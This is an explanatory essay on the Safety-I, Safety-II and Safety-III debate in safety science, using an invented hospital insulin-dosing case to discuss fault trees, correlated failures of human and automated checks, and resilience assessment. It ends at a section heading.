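# Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III: Preventing Failure, Building the Capacity to Adapt, and What Each Means for Automated Systems

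## Three ideas of what safety is

Safety science is the study of how people and organisations keep dangerous work, such as flying aircraft, running reactors or treating patients, from doing harm. Researchers largely agree on which accidents to avoid, but they disagree about what safety is. Since 2013, much of that disagreement has been framed in terms of Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III.

Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. People make it safer by finding the causes of failures and removing them or putting barriers in their way.

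In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right under varying conditions. On this view, work mostly succeeds because people adjust what they do to the circumstances, and managers should try to understand and support those adjustments.

Safety-III defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Engineers and managers pursue it by designing and running the whole system, including its staff and rules, to prevent dangerous states or keep them under control.

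Erik Hollnagel, the Danish psychologist who proposed Safety-II, coined the name "Safety-I" for the thinking he wanted to move beyond. Whether the name fits what safety engineers do is disputed.

### An insulin dose on a ward

An invented but ordinary case can illustrate all three accounts. A patient with diabetes is recovering on a general ward after an operation. The patient's body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so the staff have to supply it. Too much insulin, or the usual amount without food to match it, can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, seizures and, rarely, death. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which slows healing and can eventually become an emergency.

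Shortly before lunch, a nurse pricks the patient's finger and measures the blood sugar. The reading goes into the electronic record. Dosing software uses the reading, the patient's weight, recent doses, the limits the doctor prescribed and the carbohydrate in the ordered lunch to recommend a dose of, say, eight units of insulin. The nurse checks the patient's identity and the recommended dose, then confirms, changes or declines it. Once the nurse confirms, a pump delivers the insulin through a tube under the skin.

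People outside the room also influence the dose: the doctor, the pharmacist who supplies the insulin, the kitchen staff, the firms that make the software and the pump, and the managers who bought both and wrote the ward's protocol.

Lunch is due at half past twelve, and the software's recommendation at a quarter past is based on lunch arriving on time. Today the kitchen is running late, and the tray will not arrive until half past one. Nothing has broken, but the software has no data link to the kitchen, and the nurse, who has several other patients, may or may not have heard about the delay.

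### The basic terms

Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics who proposed Safety-III, provides the most exact vocabulary. *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines a loss as any undesired and unplanned event that kills or injures people, damages property, pollutes the environment or defeats the system's mission. Harm to a firm's reputation can count too. A hazard is a state of the system that will produce a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. On the ward, the loss would be injury to the patient from low blood sugar. The hazard that precedes it is a dose in the pump that does not match what the patient has eaten or is about to eat.

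A hazard can therefore occur many times without a loss. Leveson's 2026 paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, gives the example of a patient who receives the wrong medication. The error may do no harm, but in some cases it will, so the hospital has to control the hazard itself rather than wait for injuries. Hazards in healthcare also often conflict, as she noted in an earlier paper. Both a treatment and the lack of it can harm a patient, as with insulin.

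Risk is harder to define. It usually means the severity of an unwanted outcome combined with its likelihood. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that this definition includes one way of measuring risk and so rules out the others. She prefers to define risk as an assessment of safety and leave the method open, with or without probabilities. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, uses a looser definition from the sociologist Eugene Rosa, in which risk is a situation or event where something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain.

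A sociotechnical system is people, organisations, rules and machines considered together. Accidents such as the loss of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in January 2000, which Patriarca retells, show why the boundary is drawn so wide. The aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that holds the nose at the right angle, jammed on a flight from Mexico to Seattle, and all 88 people on board died. Investigators found the broken part, a screw-and-nut assembly, but also organisational practices, strategic decisions and gaps in regulation that had built up over years until people took them for normal. An account limited to the broken part would be true but would omit most of what anyone could change.

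The last pair of terms is work-as-imagined, the job as designers and managers picture it, and work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, Hollnagel described a hospital that bought a system for dictating patient records on the promise that it would save money on secretaries. The hospital dismissed nearly all of them, but the system did not work as it should, and about two years later the hospital had to hire many back. Hollnagel's explanation was that the developers did not understand how care is done in practice. On the insulin ward, work-as-imagined is the protocol, in which measurement, dose and meal follow one another on schedule. In work-as-done, a nurse might have learned to look down the corridor for the lunch trolley before pressing "confirm".

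### From one book to three labels

The people who now disagree started out together in resilience engineering, a field that studied how systems keep working through disturbances, including ones that nobody planned for. In his preface to *Safety-II in Practice*, written in 2016, Hollnagel dates the first noted use of the term to a presentation that David Woods, an American researcher on how people and automation work together, gave to NASA in 2000 after a series of space exploration accidents. He dates the field itself to October 2004, when a group of experts met in Söderköping, Sweden. Evans (2006), in *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the book that came out of the meeting, counted 21 papers, mostly by academics from the United States and Europe, and named Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear inspectorate as the sponsors.

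That book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, was edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson and appeared in 2006. Its opening chapter, *Prologue*, by Woods and Hollnagel, already contains the complaint that later became Safety-II. They wrote that hindsight had often, perhaps always, dominated efforts to make systems safer, because organisations usually act in response to events that have already happened.

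The labels came seven years later. Safety+Health's *Safety I and Safety II*, an explainer for safety managers, traces them to Hollnagel's 2013 paper "A Tale of Two Safeties". In the same year EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper that described the common understanding of safety, "which we shall call Safety-I". Hollnagel (2014) set out the argument at book length in *Safety-I and safety-II*. He had been holding annual meetings on resilience in healthcare since about 2013 with Robert Wears of the University of Florida and Jeffrey Braithwaite of Macquarie University, according to a twenty-year review of the field by Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) then adapted the argument for hospitals in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They blamed "glacially slow"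 progress in patient safety partly on methods that medicine had borrowed from industry just as industry was starting to doubt them.

Both white papers cite the 2006 book as a starting point. They also list STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents happen, among the models used to reason backwards from an accident to its causes, which places it under Safety-I.

Leveson answered in July 2020 with a white paper of more than a hundred pages. She wrote that after 40 years in safety engineering she did not recognise Safety-I as anything engineers do, except perhaps in a few of the least sophisticated organisations. She called it a strawman, and Safety-II "a giant step backward". She recommended instead an updated form of System Safety, a practice that American aerospace and defence engineers have followed since the 1950s. She called it Safety-III only to place it in Hollnagel's scheme, and in the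 2026 healthcare version she again says that the name is for convenience. The name Safety-I also arose by comparison, because Hollnagel needed a name for what Safety-II was meant to improve on.

Her 2020 paper reprints Hollnagel's table comparing Safety-I and Safety-II and adds two columns, one for current engineering practice and one for Safety-III. Three of its rows, shortened here, show where the accounts differ.

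| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of an accident investigation | Identify causes and contributing factors | Understand how the work usually goes right, as a basis for explaining how it went wrong | Find out why the system's controls did not prevent the loss |
| View of people | Mainly a liability or hazard | A resource that gives the system flexibility | Able to be flexible and handle surprises if the design allows it |
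| Variation in how people work | Harmful; prevent it as far as possible | Inevitable and useful; monitor and manage it | Acceptable if the design keeps it safe |

The strawman charge is partly fair. Leveson argues persuasively that aerospace engineers look for hazards long before anything crashes. But she also grants in the 2020 paper that workplace safety comes closest to Hollnagel's description, and that much of the focus in healthcare has been on investigating harm after the fact. The 2015 white paper was written for hospitals, so the description had some basis in its readers' field, though not in the one Leveson knew.

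It is also unclear how much of Safety-I Hollnagel wants to keep. In 2015 he and his colleagues proposed combining Safety-I and Safety-II, and said that many existing methods could stay in use. But in his later book *Safety-II in Practice*, as quoted by Leveson, he wrote that efforts to ensure that everything goes well should replace efforts to prevent things from going wrong. The second proposal is much easier to object to.

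By 2022 the exchange was a recognised debate. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, identified Hollnagel and Leveson as its main figures and observed that the literature on all three approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree. "Safety-III" has also acquired a meaning different from Leveson's. Bamgbade (2025), a physician, uses it in the opinion piece *From errors to resilience* for predictive analytics and real-time monitoring added to Safety-II.

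### What counts as going right

Part of the quarrel is about measurement. If safety is the absence of accidents, Hollnagel and colleagues argue, then a perfectly safe hospital gives its managers nothing to count, and they will struggle to show that their spending on safety worked. The white paper illustrates the imbalance with a failure rate of one in 10,000. Regulators, databases and conferences all deal with the one failure, and hardly anyone studies the other 9,999 cases. (For hospital patients the authors put the failure rate far higher, at a few percent and up to ten, depending on how one counts.)

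Leveson thinks counting is the wrong approach altogether, and that managers should instead argue from the design by showing which hazards they have eliminated or controlled. She also finds "goes right" too vague to use. In the healthcare paper she points out that it covers patients enjoying their meals, and also profits rising after a hospital cuts staff, although the cuts may well make care less safe. An increase in what goes right need not reduce what goes wrong, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota on the same day that it poisons the neighbourhood.

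How much Leveson's objection weakens Safety-II depends on what "right" means. In the illustration with 10,000 cases, it means only that the case did not fail. Each failure avoided is then one more success, so the two definitions describe the same state, and Safety-II adds only advice about where to look. If "right" means that the work met whatever goals its managers had, the objection holds, and a ward could score better while injuring more patients. Hollnagel and colleagues also describe Safety-II as a system's ability to succeed under varying conditions. This reading, which concerns capacity rather than a count, seems the most defensible of the three, though it leaves open how to measure that ability.

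Leveson's definition has a weakness too. Complete freedom from losses is an ideal, as she says, and engineers can only measure how close they come to it. Somebody also has to decide which losses matter. A patient, a nurse and the hospital's finance director might well list different losses for the insulin system to avoid. Leveson does not claim that engineering can settle this. She borrows the physicist Alvin Weinberg's word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer, such as how safe is safe enough.

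## Preventing failures and reducing risk

What Hollnagel calls Safety-I has a long record, and some of its best results came from changing equipment rather than people. In the United States between 1888 and 1894, coupling railway cars by hand killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000, according to Leveson's 2020 paper. Managers blamed the workers' carelessness and said they could do little but urge more care. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers so that workers would not have to step between cars. By June 1896, when railways were still installing them, *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had fallen by 35%. This improvement did not require first studying how workers usually coupled cars without injury.

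The main argument for prevention is that once engineers remove a known cause of harm, protection no longer depends on anyone's skill or attention. Engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it rarer, and if that isn't possible either, they limit the damage. For example, a boiler may have a plug that melts when the water falls too low, which lets steam escape before the boiler can burst. Similarly, a hospital insulin pump that blocks any dose above the doctor's maximum works equally well day and night.

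### Dominoes and Swiss cheese

To remove causes, investigators need some idea of how accidents happen. In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed an influential model. He drew an accident as five dominoes in a row: the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Each domino knocks over the next, so removing any of the first four prevents the injury. Heinrich thought the unsafe act or condition was the easiest to remove, and that unsafe acts caused far more accidents than unsafe conditions did.

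His evidence for that last claim was weak. He relied on accident reports, and Leveson points out that the companies investigating the accidents benefited from finding workers responsible. Before American states began passing workers' compensation laws, an employer could usually avoid paying compensation if the injured worker, or a colleague, had contributed to the accident at all.

James Reason, a British psychologist, proposed the Swiss cheese model in 1990. Each slice is a defence, and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes can be active failures, which are mistakes by people doing the work, or latent conditions, such as poor design or short staffing, which can go unnoticed for years. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. On the ward, the slices would include the prescribed limits, the software, the nurse's check and the pump's maximum. An investigator using the model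 would look beyond the nurse who pressed "confirm" to the managers who bought software with no link to the kitchen. Hollnagel and colleagues call it the best of the models they criticise.

Leveson, by contrast, regards it as the same chain of failures drawn differently, still centred on unsafe acts. She also thinks the point where an investigator stops along such a chain is arbitrary. In her example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. The investigator might call the moisture the root cause, but something let the moisture in, and somebody approved the tank. Still, the chain suggests useful measures for a bursting tank, such as lining it with stainless steel, fitting a relief valve and putting a screen around it.

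### Fault trees and acceptable risk

A fault tree adds probability calculations to the chain of events. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and the analyst adds their probabilities if these are small. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the events are independent.

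This small tree for the ward uses invented numbers. Suppose that 1% of insulin doses are wrong before checking, 0.7% because someone entered a wrong weight or reading and 0.3% because the meal will be late. A wrong dose reaches the patient only if both the nurse and a software check miss it. If the nurse misses 20% of wrong doses and the software misses 30%, wrong doses reach patients at a rate of 1% × 20% × 30%, or six in every 10,000 doses. A ward that gives 100 doses a day would deliver about 22 wrong doses a year, compared with 73 without the software check.

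An advantage of this method is that, before anyone is hurt, managers can compare the software with other measures, see which branch of the tree contributes most, and find out whether they are missing a target.

Regulators apply similar reasoning to automated equipment. In their certification guidance for large airliners, European and US regulators ask designers to show that each possible catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Regulators reached the billion-hour figure through a rough calculation, starting from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributing a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting rate of one in ten million hours among an admittedly arbitrary hundred possible catastrophic failures.

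Many factories and process plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job. The standard has four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a rarely used function such as an emergency shutdown must have less than a one in ten chance of failing dangerously when it is needed, and at level 4 the chance must be less than one in 10,000.

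Software fits this scheme badly because a program does not wear out. It does what its instructions specify, so Leveson argues that the fault lies in the requirements or the design. Aviation guidance therefore sets levels of rigour for developing and testing software instead of a failure rate. Unlike a motor's failure rate, the 30% on the ward is the share of wrong doses that the software's rules do not catch, and the software will keep missing the same kinds of wrong dose.

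Somebody also has to decide how much risk to accept. British regulators ask firms to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Leveson asks who decides what is practicable, since the person who profits from a system may judge differently from the person it could injure. The objection is fair but applies to any way of deciding when to stop reducing risk, and a published risk target at least gives the people at risk something definite to dispute.

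### When two checks miss the same dose

On the ward, the nurse and the software together miss 20% × 30%, or 6%, of wrong doses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the same arithmetic to defend imperfect AI assistants. The paper responds to a laboratory safety test whose creators judged current AI models unfit for use, partly because none scored above 70% at spotting hazards. Radpour argues that a person who spots 80% of hazards and a model that spots 70% would together miss only 6%. A tired night-shift worker who spots half would miss 15% with the model's help. These figures are projections, but they show why a mediocre second check can be worth having, especially where the first is weak.

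Radpour also warns that the danger is greatest when people defer to the software, because their errors then coincide with its own. The table below uses the ward's numbers to show how much this matters, with each row starting from 1,000 wrong doses.

| Situation | Nurse misses | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 200 | 300 | 60 |
| Nurse relies on the software, but misses are still independent | 400 | 300 | 120 |
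| Both tend to miss late meals | 200 | 300 | 130 |
| Nurse relies on the software mainly when it raises no alarm | 400 | 300 | 240 |

In the second row, the nurse has come to rely on the software and now misses 40% of wrong doses, so 12% get past both checks. That is double the original figure, though still below the 20% the nurse would miss working alone.

But the 12% also assumes that the software's misses and the nurse's are independent, because it comes from multiplying the two rates. In the third row, the software catches all 700 data-entry errors but none of the 300 late meals. The nurse misses 70 of the data-entry errors and 130 of the late meals. Their average miss rates are the same as in the first row, but more than twice as many wrong doses get through because late meals are harder for both to catch.

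The last row may show reliance on the software most realistically, since a nurse has most reason to relax when the software has raised no alarm. If the nurse misses 80% of the 300 wrong doses that the software passes, 240 reach patients, which is more than would reach them without the software. The software does more harm than good if the nurse misses more than two-thirds of the errors it passes.

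A hospital therefore needs to know how often the nurse misses a wrong dose that the software has also missed. This rate equals the nurse's overall miss rate only if the nurse's misses are independent of the software's, and the hospital can measure it only by testing the nurse and the software together.

A common-cause failure disables all the duplicate parts of a system at once. Engineers applying IEC 61508 commonly assume that some fraction of failures will be of this kind, but it is hard to know how large that fraction is. Nuclear designers place several barriers between the fuel and the public, including metal cladding, a closed cooling system, a reactor vessel and a containment building. Leveson explains that analysts treat the failures of these defences as independent because the defences work on different physical principles, and so calculate a very low probability of an accident. At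 Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement that the plant's emergency systems needed. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and someone has to check that for each plant or hospital ward.

### Is Safety-I a straw man?

Hollnagel and colleagues accept that the reasoning behind Safety-I suits machines, but they object to applying it to hospitals. They argue that it assumes analysts can understand a system by taking it apart, when the people and departments of a hospital constantly affect one another. It also assumes that each part either works or fails, which may be true of a pump's motor but poorly describes a nurse who does the job slightly differently because two colleagues are off sick. Because people vary more than other parts, managers come to see them as a liability and try to hold them to procedures. The white paper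 gives the example of a guideline on headache or asthma that runs to fifty pages or more. If emergency staff had to read and apply all of it for every such patient, they would have almost no time left for care.

The late lunch supports these objections because the danger comes from how the ward's work interacts with the kitchen's, even though nothing on the ward has broken.

Leveson answers that Hollnagel has described workplace safety and mistaken it for the whole field. Workplace safety tries to keep employees from getting hurt, and has relied heavily on training, rules, rewards and punishments. Product or system safety deals with the dangers of the things engineers build, which engineers try to design out. She says the two fields separated around the 1930s and now have different courses, regulators and departments. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper in *Safety Science*,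 lends her some support because it uses the Safety-I label for traditional efforts to prevent injuries at work.

Leveson's best evidence that engineers act before accidents happen comes from defence. Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. Most of the blame fell on pilots. Ballistic missiles had no pilots, yet four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Correcting the design would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the system in under two years. In 1966, the Department of Defense began requiring its contractors to look for hazards from the earliest stage of design.

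The US Navy made a similar change after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. It set up the SUBSAFE programme to make sure submarines could keep out water and recover from flooding. Before then the navy had lost a submarine every two or three years in peacetime, but by 2020 it had lost none of those in the programme. Leveson also points to nuclear power, where regulators license a design before the plant runs, and to aviation, where certification, audits and reports of near misses supplement crash investigations.

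These histories cannot show which measures worked, because submarine losses were few to begin with and much else about submarines changed after 1963. But engineers in these industries did work to prevent accidents before any had happened, so it is wrong to describe safety engineering as mainly reactive. The white paper's description is a little more careful, since it counts finding and containing hazards in advance as part of Safety-I.

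Leveson's paper gives Hollnagel more support on how accidents happen than she acknowledges. She writes that engineers today explain accidents as linear chains of failures, and that aircraft designers assume accidents come from failed components. She also says that complex systems usually violate the assumptions that let analysts study parts separately.

Hollnagel and colleagues say that some outcomes emerge from everyday variation in ways that cause and effect cannot explain, but Leveson thinks analysts can explain and often predict them if they study the interactions. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software registered the aircraft as still in the air and kept the pilots from using reverse thrust. The software did what its designers had specified, which supports Hollnagel's view that "worked or failed" is a poor description of such events. Investigators could still explain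 the causes, as Leveson would expect.

Hollnagel's charge about people is harder to settle. Leveson says designers keep human operators in many systems because people can deal with what the designers did not foresee. She also quotes Carl Hansen, an early safety engineer who wanted machines that made the safe action necessary and wrote in 1915 that "forgetfulness, for example, is not a crime deserving of capital punishment". But she reports that most hazard analyses she has seen deal mainly with human error and physical failure. Aviation, the industry she holds up as a model, provides an example close to Hollnagel's description. After an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, all four causes listed in the accident report were things the crew did or failed to do. One was not going back to basic radio navigation when the automation became confusing.

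Part of the dispute comes from each side's choice of examples. The white paper lists aviation among the "tractable and well-engineered" systems in which people need to adjust their work only a little, which partly exempts from its argument the industry that provides much of Leveson's evidence. Leveson said in 2020 that healthcare had never emphasised an engineering approach to patient safety. In her 2026 paper she goes further and denies that Safety-I was ever the prevailing approach anywhere, hospitals included. Hospitals do introduce infection control without waiting for a crisis, as she notes, but this does not show that their methods for analysing drug errors or late meals were any good. The straw-man charge therefore holds for aerospace engineering, but much less for hospitals.

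### How much the number is worth

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, argues in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) that a probability alone does not describe a risk. An analyst should also say how strong the knowledge behind the probability is and name the assumptions that might be wrong. For commercial flying, he cites recent figures of about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights, backed by a great deal of data. An analyst should describe the ward's figure of about 6% as based on weak knowledge, because nobody has tested whether the nurse and the software miss the same doses.

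That extra clause would have exposed the main flaw in the calculation. But an analyst can list only the assumptions that someone has noticed. Aven accepts that nobody can quantify the risk of surprise or fully describe it. He recommends testing assumptions and using red teams, groups whose job is to look for weaknesses. He also warns against dwelling on surprises, because people who think only about what might go wrong may never do anything worthwhile.

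Aven concedes some points to the resilience researchers. Aven and Thekdi (2018) wrote that risk assessments have trouble with surprises and unforeseen events, so they need to be supported by strategies that help a system keep working and recover. In the University of Stavanger podcast, Aven adds that ISO 31000, a widely used standard for risk management, does not address resilience. He also sees some value in studying what goes right. He says spare capacity can help even if nobody has identified the events it will be needed for.

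He mostly sides with Leveson on what safety means. He argues that defining safety as the ability to succeed is not useful until someone says what failure would be. But he also rejects definitions based only on the absence of unwanted events, because they leave out how severe those events are and how uncertain people are about them. That criticism applies at least partly to Leveson's own definition, freedom from unacceptable losses, which covers severity through the word "unacceptable" but leaves out uncertainty.

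Aven also wants to make resilience part of risk management. *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience* (Aven, 2021) examines the view of a "resilience school" that treats risk as the loss of function after a disturbance and leaves out the recovery. In the podcast, Aven says that improving resilience simply is managing risk. If so, much of the disagreement is about how to spend a budget. A hospital can pay for a better software check or for enough nurses that one has time to ask about the lunch trolley. Aven would compare the two using rough judgements of likelihood and knowledge. This should work for late lunches, which the hospital can count, but it is less clear how anyone would use it to value a nurse's spare time as protection against events that nobody has thought of yet.

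## Making everyday work go right

Hollnagel and his co-authors think that a nurse's spare time protects patients on ordinary days. If a nurse has a moment to look down the corridor before confirming a dose and sees that lunch is late, the patient comes to no harm. The hospital has no record of this, because it files a report only when the nurse had no time to look.

When one case in 10,000 fails, managers who study only that failure tend to assume that the other 9,999 went well because staff followed the procedure. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that they went well because people kept adjusting to the circumstances, and that managers who don't know about the adjustments may accidentally make them impossible. On the ward, managers might tell nurses to confirm every dose within two minutes, unaware that some nurses were using the delay to wait for the trolley.

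Ordinary work is also easier to study than serious accidents, which are rare and hard to explain. Everyday adjustments are small and happen all the time. The 2015 white paper therefore advises hospitals to choose what to study by frequency rather than severity. The ward would look into the mildly low readings it sees every week instead of waiting for a seizure.

That advice works only if mild and severe events share causes. Betsy Lehman, a cancer patient whose case is in the white paper, received four times an already high dose of a chemotherapy drug over four days. Watching small variations in everyday drug rounds might never have revealed that danger, but a dose limit like the one on the insulin pump could have prevented the overdose.

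### One shortcut, two outcomes

One common adjustment is what Hollnagel calls the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, the subject of his 2009 book. Thoroughness means making sure conditions are right before acting, and efficiency means spending no more time and effort than the job needs. People have to trade one against the other because nobody has time to be thorough about everything.

If a call to the kitchen takes three minutes and lunch is seriously late once a month, a nurse who called before every lunch would spend about an hour and a half each month to catch one late meal. Most nurses would look for the trolley instead, and on a busy day they might just trust the timetable.

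| | Nurse looks for the trolley | Nurse trusts the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch is on time | Patient is fine | Patient is fine, and the nurse has saved a minute |
| Lunch is an hour late | Nurse delays the dose, and the patient is fine | Patient's blood sugar falls too low |

Trusting the timetable leads to a good outcome in one row and a bad one in the other. This is what Hollnagel means by saying that success and failure happen in much the same way. He quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources". People have limited time and information, so they make approximate adjustments that usually work but sometimes fail.

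Leveson replies that if two outcomes differ, their explanations must differ too. She adds that brakes stop a car because they perform as designed, not because their performance varies. In her 2026 paper, she also says she cannot imagine why accident investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they knew that before the accident.

She is right that an explanation of the bad day has to mention the late lunch. The claim also fits brakes poorly. But the nurse did the same thing for the same reason on both days. An investigator who looked only at the bad day might write "failed to check" and send the nurse for retraining, but would not learn that most nurses trust the timetable when they are busy.

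Investigators don't always know how work usually goes. In a real case from Leveson's 2026 paper, a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm until the hospital introduced a new operation that required it. Nobody had told the nurse about the change. To explain the omission, investigators had to find out what the staff normally did.

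Managers, like nurses, trade thoroughness for efficiency. Hospitals are under pressure to treat more patients for the same money, and counting a few failures takes less time than studying thousands of successes. Hollnagel and colleagues want managers to set aside time for staff to reflect and share experience, arguing that being thorough now makes people more efficient later. For instance, a hospital that took a week to link the kitchen to the dosing software would save its nurses years of phone calls.

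### Why people have to adjust

Hollnagel (2008) argues in *From protection to resilience* that instructions can never be complete. To write complete instructions, designers would have to know how the system works and describe it in manageable detail before it changed. He calls a system that allows this "tractable", and thinks that most systems of interest today are not. Staff therefore have to fill the gaps in their instructions. The 2015 white paper adds that some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and that making staff use them all continuously would bring the system to a halt. It describes people as "the adaptive solution".

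Hollnagel also lists reasons why performance varies even when instructions have no gaps. People get tired or bored, respond to what colleagues expect, and work under changing workloads, temperatures and noise. He concludes that variation is inevitable and an asset.

The second half of that conclusion is too broad. Patients benefit when a nurse can delay a dose because lunch is late, but not when a nurse misreads eight units as eighteen at the end of a long shift. Hollnagel allows for this when he advises managers to dampen variation that threatens to get out of control and encourage variation that leads to success. But managers may struggle to tell the two apart in advance. For instance, confirming doses a few minutes early looks like good time management when lunch arrives on schedule, but it is risky when the kitchen falls behind.

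### Why the white paper wants both

Hollnagel and his co-authors still wanted hospitals to prevent failures. Their 2015 white paper proposes combining Safety-I and Safety-II because most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods, while a growing number are not. It also tells staff to stay alert to the possibility of failure. Hollnagel and colleagues had proposed the same combination for air traffic in 2013. A hospital following this advice would keep the pump's dose limit and continue investigating overdoses, but would also have someone watch ordinary lunches.

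The white paper is not entirely consistent about this, because it also says that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining normal work. The pump's limit is such a constraint, and it is useful. The statement is more plausible as a warning against trying to constrain everything. Leveson sees a similar inconsistency in Hollnagel's 2014 book, complaining that he spends 200 pages attacking successful practices and then suggests that people keep using them.

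There is also a financial reason to combine the approaches, though Hollnagel and his co-authors do not give it. They argue that spending on prevention looks wasted when no accident happens, so managers cut it in hard times. Spending on Safety-II should improve everyday work whether or not an accident was coming. A link to the kitchen does this by saving phone calls every day, but the pump's limit does nothing for the patient until someone enters a dangerous dose. A hospital that judged safety spending by its everyday benefits would therefore neglect protection against rare disasters.

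### Can more go right while more goes wrong?

Leveson's complaint that "goes right" has no clear meaning is partly aimed at an argument in Hollnagel's *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010). Hollnagel wrote that nothing can succeed and fail at the same time, so if the number of things that go right increases, the number that go wrong must decrease.

Getting more things right does not necessarily mean that fewer go wrong, because the total can grow. Suppose a ward gives 100 doses a day and gets 99 right. If it expands to 200 doses and gets 198 right, the number of wrong doses also doubles, from one to two. Hollnagel's argument therefore has to be about the share of work that goes right, not the number.

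Safety-II also needs a single standard for judging whether each event went right. In Leveson's example, a chemical plant met its quota for the day but also caused pollution, so whether the day went right depends on which of the two is used to judge it.

The best reply is that a fuller definition in the 2015 white paper counts "intended and acceptable outcomes". A day when the plant poisons its neighbours is not acceptable, so it doesn't count as going right, however much the plant produced. By this definition, increasing the share of days that go right does reduce the share that don't.

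Leveson has another objection to defining "right" simply as the absence of an adverse event. Hollnagel wrote in 2014 that things going right is more important than things not going wrong. Leveson substitutes the definition into this sentence and gets the claim that avoiding an adverse event is more important than avoiding an adverse event. Including the word "intended" in the definition avoids this problem. A ward that stopped giving insulin would cause no injuries from excess insulin, but it would not be doing its intended work.

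"Acceptable" still needs to be defined. A hospital that lists the outcomes it will not accept has more or less written the list of losses Leveson would start with. Her definition of a loss includes failure of the system's mission, so it also covers a patient who goes untreated. Once both definitions are spelled out this fully, they differ much less than the dispute over them suggests.

### Four abilities and a grid

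A hospital can have a clear definition of "right" and still not know how well it would cope with a disturbance. Hollnagel's 2010 paper defines resilience as an organisation's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep doing what it has to do. He thinks no single number can measure resilience, and proposes rating four abilities separately.

An organisation has to be able to respond to what happens, monitor what could soon become critical, anticipate developments further ahead, and learn from experience. The Resilience Analysis Grid, later renamed the Resilience Assessment Grid, is a set of questions about each ability. Raters can begin by rating each ability overall as excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient or missing. They judge how the organisation normally works rather than its latest accidents. The ratings below for the insulin ward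 are invented.

| Ability | Question for the ward | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | How quickly can staff give a patient sugar if lunch is late after a dose? | Satisfactory |
| Monitor | Does anyone tell the ward when the kitchen is running behind? | Missing |
| Anticipate | Has anyone considered how next year's new catering contract will affect mealtimes? | Deficient |
| Learn | Do nurses tell one another about doses they held back? | Unacceptable |

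More detailed questions follow, such as how long the organisation can keep up a response, or how it knows that its warning signs are valid. Hollnagel does not prescribe a balance between the abilities. Responding matters more than anticipating for a fire brigade, while the two may matter equally for a sales company. In his view, all organisations put some effort into responding, many into learning, fewer into monitoring and very few into anticipating.

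For this ward, the grid suggests a simple improvement, which is to have the kitchen send a warning. The ratings are opinions, though, and the 2010 paper does not define "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so two wards with the same profile might differ considerably. That matters less if a ward uses the grid to follow its own progress, which is closer to what Hollnagel intends. A good rating also does not guarantee good performance. In *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel calls the abilities "potentials" and accepts that an organisation may not always realise them when it needs to.

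People who use the grid have had to adapt it. *Using the resilience assessment grid*, which describes a version for hospitals, calls the original questions high-level and abstract, though Hollnagel intended users to tailor them. *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant* reports that staff at a nuclear plant believed their procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to rely on resilience for unexpected situations. The researchers therefore asked them about anomalies that might lead to a severe accident. In another version, they asked operators mainly about responding and monitoring, and the safety staff who wrote the procedures mainly about learning and anticipating.

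*The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, a review based on literature searches in May 2021, describes the grid as increasingly popular but of unclear applicability and usefulness.

### FRAM on the insulin ward

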